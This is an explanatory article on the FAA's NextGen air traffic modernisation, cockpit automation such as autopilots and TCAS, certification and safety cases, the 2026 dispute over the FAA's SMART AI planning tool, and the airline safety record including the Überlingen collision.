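# The Next Generation Air Transportation System (NextGen) and the safety case for AI-assisted automation in airliner cockpits

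## The NextGen programme and the basic terms of cockpit automation

The Next Generation Air Transportation System (NextGen) was the United States programme to modernise air traffic management, and ran from 2003 until 31 December 2025. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates American civil aviation and operates the country's air traffic control, did most of the work. The aim was to move traffic from ground radar, voice radio and fixed routes to satellite navigation, digital messages and planned flight paths. Much of the resulting equipment is in control centres and towers, but some is aboard aircraft, where it joined the autopilots and other cockpit automation that airline crews had relied on for decades.

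Manufacturers and researchers now want to add machine learning to airliner cockpits. They must first persuade a regulator that the result is safe, and the written argument for this is called a safety case. NextGen contained almost no machine learning, so it is only indirect evidence here, but it is a large, recent example of new automated tools reaching pilots through the ordinary approval process.

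### Origins and goals

NextGen began as a response to flight delays. The *Final Report* of the Aerospace Commission, a federal panel, described in November 2002 an air traffic system that still ran on the technology and operating concepts of the 1960s. On-time flights had fallen from 81.5 per cent in 1994 to 72.6 per cent in 2000, even though airlines had lengthened their scheduled flight times. The commissioners estimated that delays between 2000 and 2012 would cost $170 billion. They supported the FAA's existing plan to add 30 per cent more capacity by 2012, but expected delays that year to be at least as bad as in 2000 even if every project finished on schedule. They noted that a typical controller can keep track of four to seven aircraft at a time, and they wanted a "highly automated" system in which controllers would manage the overall flow of traffic instead of directing every flight.

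The Aerospace Commission also described why airlines delay installing new equipment. The government buys the equipment on the ground, but airlines buy the equipment in their aircraft. An airline that installs a new device early pays more for it, risks a change of standard, and gains little until most other aircraft have the same device. It is therefore sensible for each airline to wait, which stalls modernization of the whole system. The commission suggested that the government pay for some or all of the airborne equipment.

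Congress acted the next year. The U.S. Congress' *Vision 100—Century of Aviation Reauthorization Act* (2003), which became law on 12 December, created a Joint Planning and Development Office inside the FAA. The office was to work with NASA and the departments of Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security, and to write an integrated plan for a system that could meet the demand of 2025. The Act also contains seven broad goals. The new system was to:

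- improve safety, security, efficiency, quality and affordability;
- use data from new ground-based and space-based technologies;
- combine data from several agencies;
- build on existing investments;
- leave room for substantial growth;
- accommodate aircraft from airliners to drones;
- take account of noise and emissions in the design of flight paths around airports.

The Department of Transportation published the Integrated Plan on 15 December 2004. Its six goals were more concrete, though only the one on capacity came with numbers:

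- Keep the United States in the lead in world aviation, with lower costs and common global standards.
- Expand capacity to handle up to three times the traffic of the day, cut domestic door-to-door travel time by 30 per cent, and have 95 per cent of flights on time.
- Keep aviation the safest mode of transport and improve on its record.
- Reduce noise, emissions and fuel consumption.
- Support national defence while restricting civilian flying as little as possible.
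- Protect the system against new threats without slowing passengers and cargo.

The planners thought daily passengers might rise from about 2 million to 4 or 5 million. They were less sure about flights, which could grow 1.4 to 3 times depending on the size of the aircraft. The high estimate relied on a forecast that thousands of very small jets would operate as air taxis and might account for 40 per cent of daily operations by 2025. Fleets on that scale never appeared, so the threefold figure is best read as the top of the range the planners wanted to be ready for.

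The U.S. Congress also set NextGen's end date in *Public Law 118–63* (2024), which required the FAA to bring the key programmes into operation by 31 December 2025. The NextGen office closed on that day, and any unfinished work passed to a new Airspace Modernization Office. According to the FAA's *NextGen Annual Report* (2024), installation of one of the main tower systems at airports was due to continue until 2029.

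By then a successor was under way. The Secretary of Transportation had announced the Brand New Air Traffic Control System in May 2025, and Congress gave it $12.5 billion that July. The FAA plans to finish the first phase by December 2028 but has no date for the second, according to *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. The second phase is to bring new automation for tracking aircraft and optimising traffic.

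### The parts of NextGen

The FAA's *NextGen Final Report* (2025) covers a long list of systems. These are the main ones on the ground:

- En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM) is the computer system with which controllers at 20 regional centres manage high-altitude traffic.
- The Traffic Flow Management System helps managers balance demand against capacity across the whole country.
- Time Based Flow Management (TBFM) schedules aircraft over a chosen point so that they arrive with the right spacing.
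- The Terminal Flight Data Manager gives towers electronic flight records in place of paper strips, and schedules movements between gate and runway.
- System Wide Information Management is the network over which the FAA and airlines share flight, weather and surveillance data.
- The NextGen Weather Processor analyses aviation weather in real time for controllers and traffic managers.

Another three need equipment in the aircraft as well as on the ground:

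- With Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B), an aircraft works out its position by satellite and broadcasts it to ground stations and to other aircraft.
- Data Communications, or Data Comm, carries text messages between controllers and pilots.
- Performance Based Navigation lets a suitably equipped aircraft fly a path defined by coordinates, where older routes ran from one radio beacon to the next.

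The FAA broke the stalemate over who would install ADS-B first by making the transmitter, ADS-B Out, compulsory in much of controlled US airspace from 2020. The receiver, ADS-B In, can show pilots the traffic around them but remains optional. All these parts of NextGen were meant to lead to trajectory-based operations, in which controllers and airlines manage traffic using an agreed path in space and time for each flight. When the programme closed, the FAA still classed these operations as a future initiative.

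### What three cockpit systems do

An autopilot keeps the aircraft on targets that the crew has chosen, such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of climb. If the pilot selects 10,000 feet and the aircraft is at 9,800, the autopilot calculates an error of 200 feet and moves the control surfaces to raise the nose slightly. It repeats the calculation many times a second and eases the nose back down as the error shrinks. Engineers chose the equations and constants it uses. At suitably equipped airports, some autopilots can also follow radio beams all the way to touchdown.

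A flight management system is a computer that holds the route, a model of the aircraft's performance, and a database of airports, waypoints and procedures, which airlines update every 28 days. The crew enters the route, the weight and the forecast winds. The computer estimates the aircraft's position from satellite, inertial and radio sources, and calculates the path, the speeds, the fuel left at the destination and the point where the descent should begin. Pilots can use these figures for reference while flying the aircraft themselves, or engage a mode in which the autopilot flies the calculated path.

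The collision-avoidance system on today's airliners is called TCAS, for Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, measures distance from the delay in each reply, and reads altitude from the reply itself. Its central quantity is a time:

time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots are about 30 seconds from their closest point. If their altitudes are also too close, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) first issues a traffic advisory, typically 20 to 48 seconds before the closest point, so that the crew looks for the other aircraft. With 15 to 35 seconds left, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. The two aircraft exchange signals so that one does not climb into the other. On most aircraft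 types the pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand, but on some newer airliners the autopilot can fly it.

### Acting, advising and learning

These examples differ in whether a pilot or the automation moves the controls. Once engaged, an autopilot flies the aircraft until someone disconnects it or it disconnects itself. TCAS, in its usual form, advises the pilots. It is an example of decision support, which is automation that gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions while a person decides and acts. The flight management system can either control the aircraft or advise the pilots, depending on the mode.

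A pilot who receives a resolution advisory has about five seconds to respond, and standard procedures call for following it even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The pilot formally makes the decision, but in practice is expected to comply unless there is a strong reason not to, so a wrong advisory could do almost as much harm as a wrong control movement. Labelling a function "decision support" therefore does little to establish how safe it has to be.

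Machine learning is a separate matter, because it concerns how people made the function and not what the function does. In conventional software, engineers write the rule. In machine learning they choose a model with many adjustable numbers, often millions, and supply examples of inputs with the desired outputs. A training procedure then changes the numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes the final rule, and usually nobody can read it off the numbers afterwards. A learned function can act or advise, just as a conventional one can:

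| | Engineers wrote the rule | A model learned the rule from data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Acts on the aircraft** | An autopilot holding an altitude | A neural network steering along a runway centreline |
| **Advises a person** | TCAS calling for a climb | A neural network marking a runway in a camera image for the pilot |

In airliners, the left-hand column describes equipment in daily use and the right-hand column mostly research and proposals. Some cases fall in between, such as ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. Instead of writing each advisory by hand, engineers had a computer calculate a very large table of them by optimising against a probabilistic model of how aircraft meet. This is closer to solving an equation than to learning from examples, because the designers stated the model and the penalties explicitly.

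Most cockpit automation and nearly all of NextGen belong firmly on the left. TBFM, which the FAA calls a "decision support tool", schedules traffic by predicting when each aircraft will reach a point and assigning times that keep aircraft apart. In 2024 the FAA still placed technologies that "learn from accumulated data" in the modernisation that would follow NextGen. Any exceptions are most likely to be in the offline analysis of safety records rather than in live traffic control.

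The 2004 plan included computer-based decision aids and protected zones around critical sites, where computers would take over an unauthorised aircraft and divert it to a nearby airfield. The FAA's main traffic tools instead left decisions with controllers and pilots.

In 2026, after the NextGen programme had closed, the FAA launched a project that uses artificial intelligence to help manage traffic. Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, put its cost at $875 million and reported critics' objection that it would not solve the larger problems of air traffic control. In a press release, the agency announced SMART, a platform that combines 200 data streams to produce recommendations on managing airspace and scheduling flights. SMART is therefore decision support on the ground, whatever technique produces the recommendations.

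### Who approves what

The FAA certifies aircraft designs in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the European Union. A manufacturer that wants to sell in both markets needs both agencies to accept the design, although each relies heavily on the other's findings under a bilateral agreement. EASA does not control air traffic, which in Europe is mostly the job of national providers.

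Because the FAA also runs air traffic control, the ground and aircraft parts of a system like Data Comm enter service by different routes. The FAA buys and tests the ground part itself, then decides that it is ready for use. The company that supplies the aircraft part must apply for approval and show that its design meets the rules. In the 2024 Act, the U.S. Congress lists the certification of aircraft and equipment separately from pilot certificates, operator certificates and operational approvals, so even after a design is approved, an airline may need further permission before its crews can use a new device in a particular way.

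Certification here means the regulator's formal finding that a design meets the airworthiness rules. Many of those rules require a result, such as that equipment perform its intended function or that the worst failures be extraordinarily rare, but leave the method open. A means of compliance is a method that the regulator accepts for showing that a rule is met. For conventional aircraft software, it is usually an industry standard that sets out how to write requirements, trace code to them and test the result. An applicant may propose another method, but the regulator must then agree to the method as well as the product.

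The Aerospace Commission had already complained about this before NextGen existed. It said that FAA standards mostly suited separate components, while real systems had become integrated and dependent on software. A company might have to design and build something new before it learned whether the FAA would accept its approach. The commissioners proposed that the FAA certify manufacturers' internal processes for design, testing and quality, and focus its own staff on the most critical questions. The 2004 planners adopted a similar idea. Its drawback is that a regulator that examines processes sees less of each product and depends more on the manufacturer's honesty and competence.

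A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For an autopilot that holds altitude in cruise, the main claim would be that it is safe for that purpose. The supporting reasons would be that engineers have identified the ways it can fail, that the dangerous failures are rare enough, and that the crew can notice and correct the others. Analyses, tests and flight trials would support each reason. The case would also have to state its assumptions, such as that a pilot is at the controls and can disconnect the autopilot in time, because the argument fails if that assumption is false, even if every test result is correct.

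Airliner certification has seldom required a single document of this kind, which is more familiar from British practice in nuclear power, railways and offshore oil. An aircraft manufacturer normally submits many compliance reports, and much of the argument connecting them is implicit in the standards it followed. This works when the standards suit the technology. But a standard that depends on tracing each piece of code to a written requirement is poorly suited to software whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers set by training, so the applicant has to spell out the reasoning that was previously implicit.

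## How NextGen changed the pilot's task, and what it delivered

Most of NextGen's equipment is in control centres and towers, and pilots notice it only through the instructions they receive. But ADS-B, Data Comm and performance-based navigation also changed work in the cockpit, mainly by replacing speech and radio beacons with data that a computer can use directly. Crews now talk and type less, and spend more time checking the data in the computer.

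### ADS-B and the traffic display

ADS-B Out broadcasts the aircraft's identity, altitude, speed and satellite position about once a second, along with how reliable that position is. This gives controllers more current positions than long-range radar, which updates only about every 12 seconds. The crew has little to do except enter the right flight number and respond if a fault light comes on.

ADS-B In shows pilots the position, flight number and speed of each nearby aircraft on a screen. TCAS also displays traffic, but without flight numbers, and it measures direction only roughly. When a controller tells a pilot to follow a particular airliner, the pilot can find it on the ADS-B In display.

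An ADS-B ground station relies on the position an aircraft transmits instead of measuring it as radar does. An error in the aircraft's satellite receiver therefore appears on the controller's screen and on every traffic display nearby. The broadcasts also don't prove who sent them, so someone with a suitable transmitter could make a nonexistent aircraft appear on those displays. Controllers can check ADS-B against radar, which the FAA has kept in service. Pilots can check by looking out of the window and by using TCAS, which makes its own distance measurements. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity*, published in September 2026, calls for the FAA to do more about threats to aircraft communications in general.

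### Interval management

Controllers normally space arriving aircraft by watching the gaps between them and radioing a series of speed instructions. Interval management replaces most of those instructions with a single one, such as to cross a given point 108 seconds behind a named aircraft. The crew enters the interval and the flight number of the aircraft ahead, and the avionics calculate the speed needed to achieve that interval.

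Suppose the aircraft ahead will cross the point at 12:00:00. The follower is 40 nautical miles from the point at a ground speed of 240 knots, so it needs another 600 seconds and will cross at 12:02:00. That is a gap of 120 seconds. To reduce it to 108, the follower must cover the distance in 588 seconds:

required ground speed = 40 nautical miles ÷ 588 seconds ≈ 245 knots

The avionics correct this for wind and display an airspeed. The pilot checks that it is reasonable and sets it as the autopilot's target. If the aircraft ahead slows down, the avionics detect the change from its ADS-B broadcasts and calculate a new speed.

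The value of this to an airport depends on the average gap between landings:

arrivals per hour = 3,600 ÷ average gap in seconds

Controllers add a buffer to the minimum safe gap between arrivals because aircraft never arrive exactly when intended. More accurate timing reduces this buffer and leaves the minimum unchanged. For example, suppose the minimum is 90 seconds, timing errors follow a normal distribution, and controllers accept that one arrival in 20 will need a late correction. The average gap must then be 1.65 standard deviations above the minimum. A standard deviation of 18 seconds requires an average gap of about 120 seconds, which gives 30 arrivals an hour. Reducing the standard deviation to 11 seconds shortens the average gap to about 108 seconds, which gives about 33.

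The full gain also requires every following aircraft to have the equipment. If only 30 per cent have it, the average gap falls to 116.4 seconds and the runway handles about 31 arrivals an hour. If the airport has fewer than 30 arrivals waiting to land, it gains nothing.

Interval management fails safely if the broadcasts from the aircraft ahead stop, because the avionics can no longer provide a speed and the controller goes back to giving instructions. A wrong flight number is worse, because the avionics would hold an accurate interval behind the wrong aircraft and the displayed speeds might look normal. Small corrections can also grow as they pass down a long line of aircraft, so engineers have to consider the whole line when they choose the control equations.

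The FAA began trials of ADS-B In in 2021 with American Airlines and the avionics maker Aviation Communications & Surveillance Systems. They covered three uses of the equipment in airline service:

- Assisted visual separation lets a pilot who has already seen the aircraft ahead keep track of it on the display, for example when it disappears against city lights. The FAA finished a benefit analysis in 2022, and crews still use the function.
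- Assisted separation on approach relies on the display more heavily, and does not require the pilot to see the other aircraft first. The evaluation at Dallas-Fort Worth ended in February 2025.
- Initial interval management uses speeds from the avionics, as in the example above. The evaluation at Albuquerque Center ended in November 2024.

The FAA gives these places and dates in the surveillance chapter of its closing account, but it gives no measurements there and refers readers to separate evaluation reports. It calls the applications "early indicators of what comes next", without claiming a proven gain. Albuquerque Center handles aircraft en route, not at the runway, so a trial there could show how well crews hold an interval but not how many aircraft an airport can land. The increase from 30 to 33 arrivals is therefore a calculation of what better precision would yield, not a trial result.

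Responsibility for separating the aircraft also differs. The controller keeps it in interval management, but the pilot takes it over in the two forms of assisted separation. A misleading display therefore matters more in assisted separation, even though the equipment is much the same.

### Digital clearances

Before Data Comm, a controller read the departure route aloud, and a pilot wrote it down, read it back and typed it into the flight management system. When thunderstorms closed a route, every affected crew had to repeat this on the same busy frequency. With Data Comm, the controller sends the route as a text message. A chime sounds, the message appears on a cockpit screen, and the crew reads it, then accepts it, rejects it or asks for time. In many aircraft, the pilots can then load the new route into the flight management system with one button and compare it with the message before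 activating it.

Data Comm began at airport towers in 2016. By 2025, according to the FAA, it covered 65 airports and more than 11,000 equipped aircraft. All 20 regional centres with the ERAM system could also send messages to aircraft at high altitude, and more than 8,000 aircraft had the equipment for this service. The agency credits Data Comm with reducing radio congestion and misunderstandings, but it gives figures only for airports and aircraft, not for errors.

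Text also has weaknesses. Sending, reading and answering a message can take much longer than a spoken exchange, so controllers still use voice for anything urgent. Pilots also overhear fewer instructions to other crews, from which they used to learn where the traffic and turbulence were. A revised route that differs from the old one by a single waypoint is easy to misread. The load button removes typing errors, but it copies any mistake in the controller's message into the aircraft's computer. When the link fails, the crew goes back to the radio.

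### Performance-based navigation

A performance-based procedure is a list of waypoint coordinates, often with altitudes and speeds, in the flight management system's database. The crew selects the procedure the controller assigned, checks the waypoints against the published chart, and then usually monitors the autopilot as it flies the path. The path can curve around a mountain or a suburb, which a route between radio beacons could not easily do, and it can allow a long descent with the engines near idle.

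Each procedure has a required accuracy. On a procedure labelled RNP 0.3 (Required Navigation Performance), the aircraft must stay within 0.3 nautical miles of the intended path for at least 95 per cent of the flying time. The equipment must also monitor its own accuracy and warn the crew when it can no longer meet the requirement. Area navigation (RNAV), a simpler category, also sets an accuracy requirement but does not require the warning.

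One common error occurs even when all the equipment is working. The controller changes the runway late, the crew selects the procedure for the old runway or overlooks an altitude limit, and the autopilot precisely follows the wrong path. The crew can catch the error by comparing the screen with the chart, but they have the least time to do this when the change comes late.

### When the satellite signal fails

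Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach an aircraft. A jammer on the ground can drown them out, so the receiver can no longer calculate its position. A spoofer transmits imitation signals, and the receiver may go on calculating a position that looks valid but is wrong. Jamming is easier to handle because the crew normally gets a warning. Spoofing can mislead the flight management system, ADS-B and the terrain warning system at the same time, since all three may take their position from the same receiver.

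An airliner can continue for a while on inertial sensors, which track its movement from a known starting point but drift with time. For longer outages the FAA has been improving a network of ground beacons called Distance Measuring Equipment (DME). The aircraft sends a pulse, and the beacon replies after a fixed delay of 50 microseconds:

distance = speed of light × (time until the reply − 50 microseconds) ÷ 2

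A reply after about 668 microseconds means the beacon is 50 nautical miles away. One distance places the aircraft somewhere on a circle, and a second beacon gives another circle that crosses the first at two points. The computer keeps the point that fits the aircraft's last known position. The method works badly when both beacons lie in nearly the same direction, because the circles cross at a shallow angle and a small timing error moves the crossing point a long way.

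In 2025 the FAA changed frequencies, extended the usable range of some beacons and added new ones where coverage had gaps, so that aircraft with the right equipment can keep flying performance-based routes without satellites. The agency plans to finish the high-altitude backup by 2030 and the one for the busier airspace around airports between 2031 and 2035. The beacons cannot supply a position good enough to meet ADS-B's requirements, so without satellites controllers would have to rely on radar.

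### Trajectory-based operations

Trajectory-based operations were meant to combine these parts. The ground system and the airline would set a path and a series of times, Data Comm would carry any changes, the flight management system would fly the path, and ADS-B would show how closely the aircraft was following it. For the pilot, the main addition is a required time of arrival. The crew enters it with a waypoint, and the computer adjusts the speed to meet it.

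Wind is the usual difficulty. An aircraft 300 nautical miles from the waypoint, at a ground speed of 450 knots, will arrive in 40 minutes. If the headwind is 20 knots stronger than forecast, it will be nearly two minutes late, which is about the gap between two landings. The computer can command more speed, but an airliner at cruising altitude can fly only within a narrow range of speeds. A line of thunderstorms can also make the agreed path unusable for everyone at once. If the computers on the ground and in the aircraft use different wind forecasts, they will calculate different possible arrival times.

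For most flights this is still a plan. TBFM, the FAA's ground-based scheduling tool, already assigns times, but controllers generally meet them by giving pilots ordinary headings and speeds, so the pilot may never see the assigned time.

### What the programme delivered

The fullest independent assessment is *Observations and Lessons Learned From OIG Reviews*, a memorandum that the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) issued on 29 September 2025, three months before the programme closed. The auditors found that by the end of 2024 the FAA had achieved about 16 per cent of the total benefits it expected from NextGen. They called the result "delayed, over budget, and less transformational" than the original plan, as quoted in AVweb's *NextGen Program Falls Significantly Short Report Finds*.

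Press reports of this memorandum gave two very different costs for NextGen. *FAA ‘NextGen’ US air traffic reform effort faces lengthy delays, over budget* (Shepardson, 2025) called it a $15 billion project, while Flying's *NextGen Stalls Out After $36 Billion Push* gave the larger figure in its title. Gilbert's *DOT OIG Report Highlights FAA’s Hits and Misses on NextGen ATC Upgrade* includes both figures. The whole effort was estimated at $36 billion, and the FAA counts $15 billion as spent so far.

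The apparent return depends heavily on which cost figure is used. The FAA projects benefits of $36 billion to $63 billion by 2040, which is $2.40 to $4.20 for each dollar if the cost is $15 billion, but only $1.00 to $1.75 if it is $36 billion. Most of the benefit is still to come. If the 16 per cent is a share of this same projection, the programme had produced roughly $6 billion to $10 billion in benefits by the end of 2024, less than the FAA had spent.

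Projections of NextGen's benefits have shrunk. The FAA once expected $161 billion in benefits by 2030, which the Inspector General at the time considered too optimistic. Flying's *DOT's Inspector General Questions FAA's Assumptions on Next Gen* reports that he questioned the value the agency had placed on passengers' time. Airlines complained that combining all the benefits into one total misrepresented what they would gain themselves.

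Much of the shortfall came from late or abandoned projects. The new tower system, the weather processor and Data Comm each fell years behind and cost more than planned, according to Flying. The FAA cancelled a new voice switch for controllers, which delayed that upgrade by a decade or more. The auditors blamed the lack of an effective process for identifying and managing risks, and a gap between long-term plans and the work of writing requirements and building systems. They had already made more than 200 recommendations in 50 reports since 2006.

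NextGen's ambitions also narrowed, from redesigning air traffic control to replacing old equipment piece by piece. The FAA had said in a progress report that all the major systems would be in place by 2025. In 2024, the Inspector General concluded that NextGen would be less transformative than promised, according to AIN's *DOT Inspector General Report Faults FAA NextGen Progress* (2024). AVweb's *What Happened?* reports that many key technologies are now scheduled for the next decade.

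Airlines' slowness to equip their aircraft added to this. The Aerospace Commission had explained in 2002 why each airline prefers to wait for the others to equip first. In the interval-management figures above, a runway gains one arrival an hour instead of three when 30 per cent of aircraft are equipped. The FAA required ADS-B Out but never ADS-B In or Data Comm, so the benefits of those two depended on what airlines chose to buy.

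NextGen's benefits were probably also smaller because demand was weaker than planners had prepared for, which left less congestion to relieve. They thought the system might have to carry 4 or 5 million passengers a day by 2025, but the GAO puts the current figure at 3 million, on more than 44,000 flights.

The FAA's own closing account is much more favourable. In it, the agency credits NextGen with efficiency gains "on the order of tens of billions of dollars" between 2008 and 2025. The figure comes from what the FAA calls a Scientific Estimate of benefits that nobody had previously quantified. Analysts made the estimate from public information by assuming how gains grow as systems spread and begin to work together. The FAA describes the values as illustrative, not as an official cost-benefit finding.

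The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The FAA mostly lists what it installed, and by that measure NextGen achieved a good deal, since satellite surveillance covers most controlled airspace and Data Comm is in daily use. The auditors compared the benefits with what the agency had promised. Their figure is better evidence of whether NextGen delivered the promised benefits, because the FAA's estimate depends on assumptions about those benefits.

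### The successor programme and SMART

The Brand New Air Traffic Control System is meant to replace the core automation, communications and surveillance networks. The FAA's plan costs $31.5 billion, of which Congress has so far provided $12.5 billion. The Inspector General advised the agency to plan more realistically this time, supervise its purchases more closely, strengthen cybersecurity and train its workforce better.

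The FAA started work on one piece of the new traffic software, Flow Management Data and Services, under NextGen. It will replace the Traffic Flow Management System, which was nearing the end of its life. In June 2026 the FAA gave the contract to Air Space Intelligence, as announced in its *MODERN SKIES* (2026). The AI-driven tool SMART is an enhancement within this replacement.

The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the tool of the same name as a "planning layer" alongside existing systems. The software analyses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other constraints, predicts where traffic will exceed capacity, and suggests different routes or departure times, ideally before the aircraft leave. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

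The software's output passes through several people before it reaches a pilot. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) describes a team near Washington that studies the data and sends recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which relays them to controllers around the country to consider. A pilot would presumably receive an ordinary change of route, by voice or Data Comm, with no indication that software had suggested it.

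The FAA started using SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026 and extended it nationwide on 10 November. By then the tool had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each, according to agency figures in Ryan (2026), *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*. The 180 flights amount to fewer than four a day. The savings must be estimates, since they compare each flight with one that never took place, and they are evidence about efficiency, not safety.

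On 13 October, well before the national launch, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee had asked the Government Accountability Office to review the tool (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*). They wanted its auditors to examine how the FAA had assessed and managed the safety risks, which performance measures the agency was using, and how it was introducing the tool (Wilkinson, 2026, *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*). They feared that SMART might interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information".

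"Hallucination", the term for false statements that language models sometimes produce, may be the wrong word for SMART's errors. Officials describe SMART as predictive analytics, though lawmakers were still asking in October which models it uses. A system that forecasts traffic and weather would be more likely to fail by making a bad forecast, which a busy controller could find just as hard to recognise.

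The government publicly defended the tool in response to a different letter, in which more than two dozen lawmakers had asked the FAA to pause it. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and said that controllers would always control the airspace. His department added that the system does not actively manage aircraft in flight, as reported by Shepardson (2026), in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*.

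This defence addresses who has authority, but the auditors were asked to look at how the FAA had assessed the risk. A tool that controls nothing can still recommend sending many aircraft through the same gap between storms. If the forecast is wrong and nobody notices, controllers have to manage a crowded sector in bad weather. They and TCAS could still prevent a collision, so extra workload and delay are more likely, but a risk assessment would need to establish that.

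The dispute grew in November. A telecommunications failure stopped departures across the country for nearly five hours on 13 November, three days after the expansion. The FAA ruled out SMART as a cause because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Twenty-four House Democrats complained on 24 November that they had seen no substantive evidence of proper validation, and raised reports of retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*.

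### Approving a ground tool

The lawmakers' letter requesting a pause, dated 9 October, lists the steps that a ground tool would normally go through (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They asked whether the FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control, had carried out a safety risk evaluation and whether officials had signed the resulting document. In such an evaluation, specialists list what could go wrong, judge how severe and how likely each hazard is, and decide what to do about it. The lawmakers also asked about the In-Service Decision, by which the FAA declares a system ready for operational use. The FAA made this decision in 2025 for the fuller version of the Terminal Flight Data Manager at Charlotte airport.

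Because SMART uses AI, it is also subject to White House rules for federal agencies. These rules treat AI in traffic control as high-impact and call for testing before use, an impact assessment with independent review, and training for operators. The lawmakers asked whether the Department of Transportation had classified SMART as high-impact and, if so, requested the records. They also understood that the Washington trial would last 90 days before any wider use, but the national expansion came after 50 days.

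The FAA both runs and oversees this process. Its Air Traffic Organization chooses the tool, assesses the risk, accepts whatever risk remains and uses the tool. Another FAA office oversees the organization's safety work, but both answer to the same Administrator. With aircraft equipment, the applicant is an outside company, and the FAA can refuse it. An advantage of the ground process is that the agency can start in one region, watch the results and switch the tool off centrally if they are bad. A manufacturer can't centrally switch off equipment installed in thousands of aircraft, which is one reason to demand more evidence beforehand.

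SMART's entry into service is therefore weak support for putting a similar model in the cockpit. A company that built one into an aircraft's avionics to suggest new routes to the pilots would have to apply for certification from the beginning and satisfy rules that did not apply to SMART.

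## What automation has done for airline safety and how pilots rely on it

A company that wants to put a new advisory tool in a cockpit has to argue that the tool will make flying safer. The general argument is that crews make errors, that automation prevents some of them, and that it introduces fewer errors than it prevents. The record supports the first two claims fairly well. The third is much harder to test because accident reports don't cover crashes that the autopilot prevented.

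### Crews make errors

An FAA research briefing from 2013 lists pilot error as a primary factor in 66 to 75 per cent of all accidents. This is not the share that automation could prevent, because it includes crashes that automation helped to cause when the crew misunderstood it.

The figure also leaves out the problems that crews correct. PARC/CAST (2013), an FAA-sponsored working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, used data that trained observers collected on 9,155 ordinary flights. Equipment malfunctioned on 20 per cent of them, and bad weather posed a threat on almost 60 per cent. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had originally entered it in the flight management system. The group concluded that pilots frequently reduce risk and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. Automation that takes over a pilot's task therefore has to make the corrections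 the pilot would have made, as well as avoid the pilot's mistakes.

### The record before and after two warning systems

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The FAA then required airliners to carry a ground proximity warning system, which measures height with a radio altimeter and sounds an alarm when the ground gets closer too quickly. The early versions measured only the height directly below the aircraft, so they gave little warning of a steep slope ahead. An American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, about 12 seconds after its alarm began, and 159 people died. Newer systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and can warn much earlier. American passenger airlines have not lost a jet in a crash of this kind since Cali.

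The FAA required TCAS on larger airliners by the end of 1993. In the 20 years before 1994, there were two fatal mid-air collisions involving passenger jets over the United States, at San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986. From 1994 to 2025 there was one, between a regional jet and an Army helicopter near Washington in January 2025. They collided at a height where TCAS does not issue resolution advisories, because an instruction to descend could send an aircraft into the ground.

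This looks like a large improvement, but the numbers are very small. At the earlier rate of one collision in ten years, the 32 years from 1994 would have produced about 3.2. If collisions occur independently:

probability of one or none = e^(−3.2) × (1 + 3.2) ≈ 0.17

So there was roughly a one-in-six chance of a record this good even if TCAS had made no difference. Traffic also grew, which strengthens the case for TCAS somewhat, because more collisions would have been expected without it.

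Other things changed in the same years. After Cerritos, the FAA required small aircraft near the busiest airports to carry transponders that report altitude, which helped controllers as well as TCAS. Controllers got their own automatic alerts, and airlines trained crews to challenge each other's mistakes. PARC/CAST credits the low accident rate to a combination of aircraft systems, training, pilots' skill, procedures and better safety data, and doesn't try to estimate how much each contributed.

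Individual flights provide better evidence because flight recorders can show that an alarm sounded and the aircraft pulled up and cleared a mountain. Automation has also helped in emergencies that the pilots otherwise handled themselves. When an Airbus lost both engines over New York in 2009 and the captain ditched in the Hudson, the flight controls limited the angle of the wings to the airflow, which protects against a stall. PARC/CAST counts this as a contribution to safety.

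### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a DHL cargo Boeing carrying two were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone, moving between two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and the main telephone system, so a German controller who saw the danger could not reach him.

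The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the last minute before the two aircraft collided. Forty-three seconds before impact, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, when the pilot in command had already announced the descent, TCAS instructed them to climb. The copilot objected that it said "climb" and was told that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's TCAS instructed its crew to descend, and they did. The controller repeated his instruction and told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet while both were descending, killing everyone aboard.

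AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) puts the climb advisory before the controller's first instruction. In the FAA's timeline, the instruction came first, so following the advisory would have meant reversing a decision the crew had already made.

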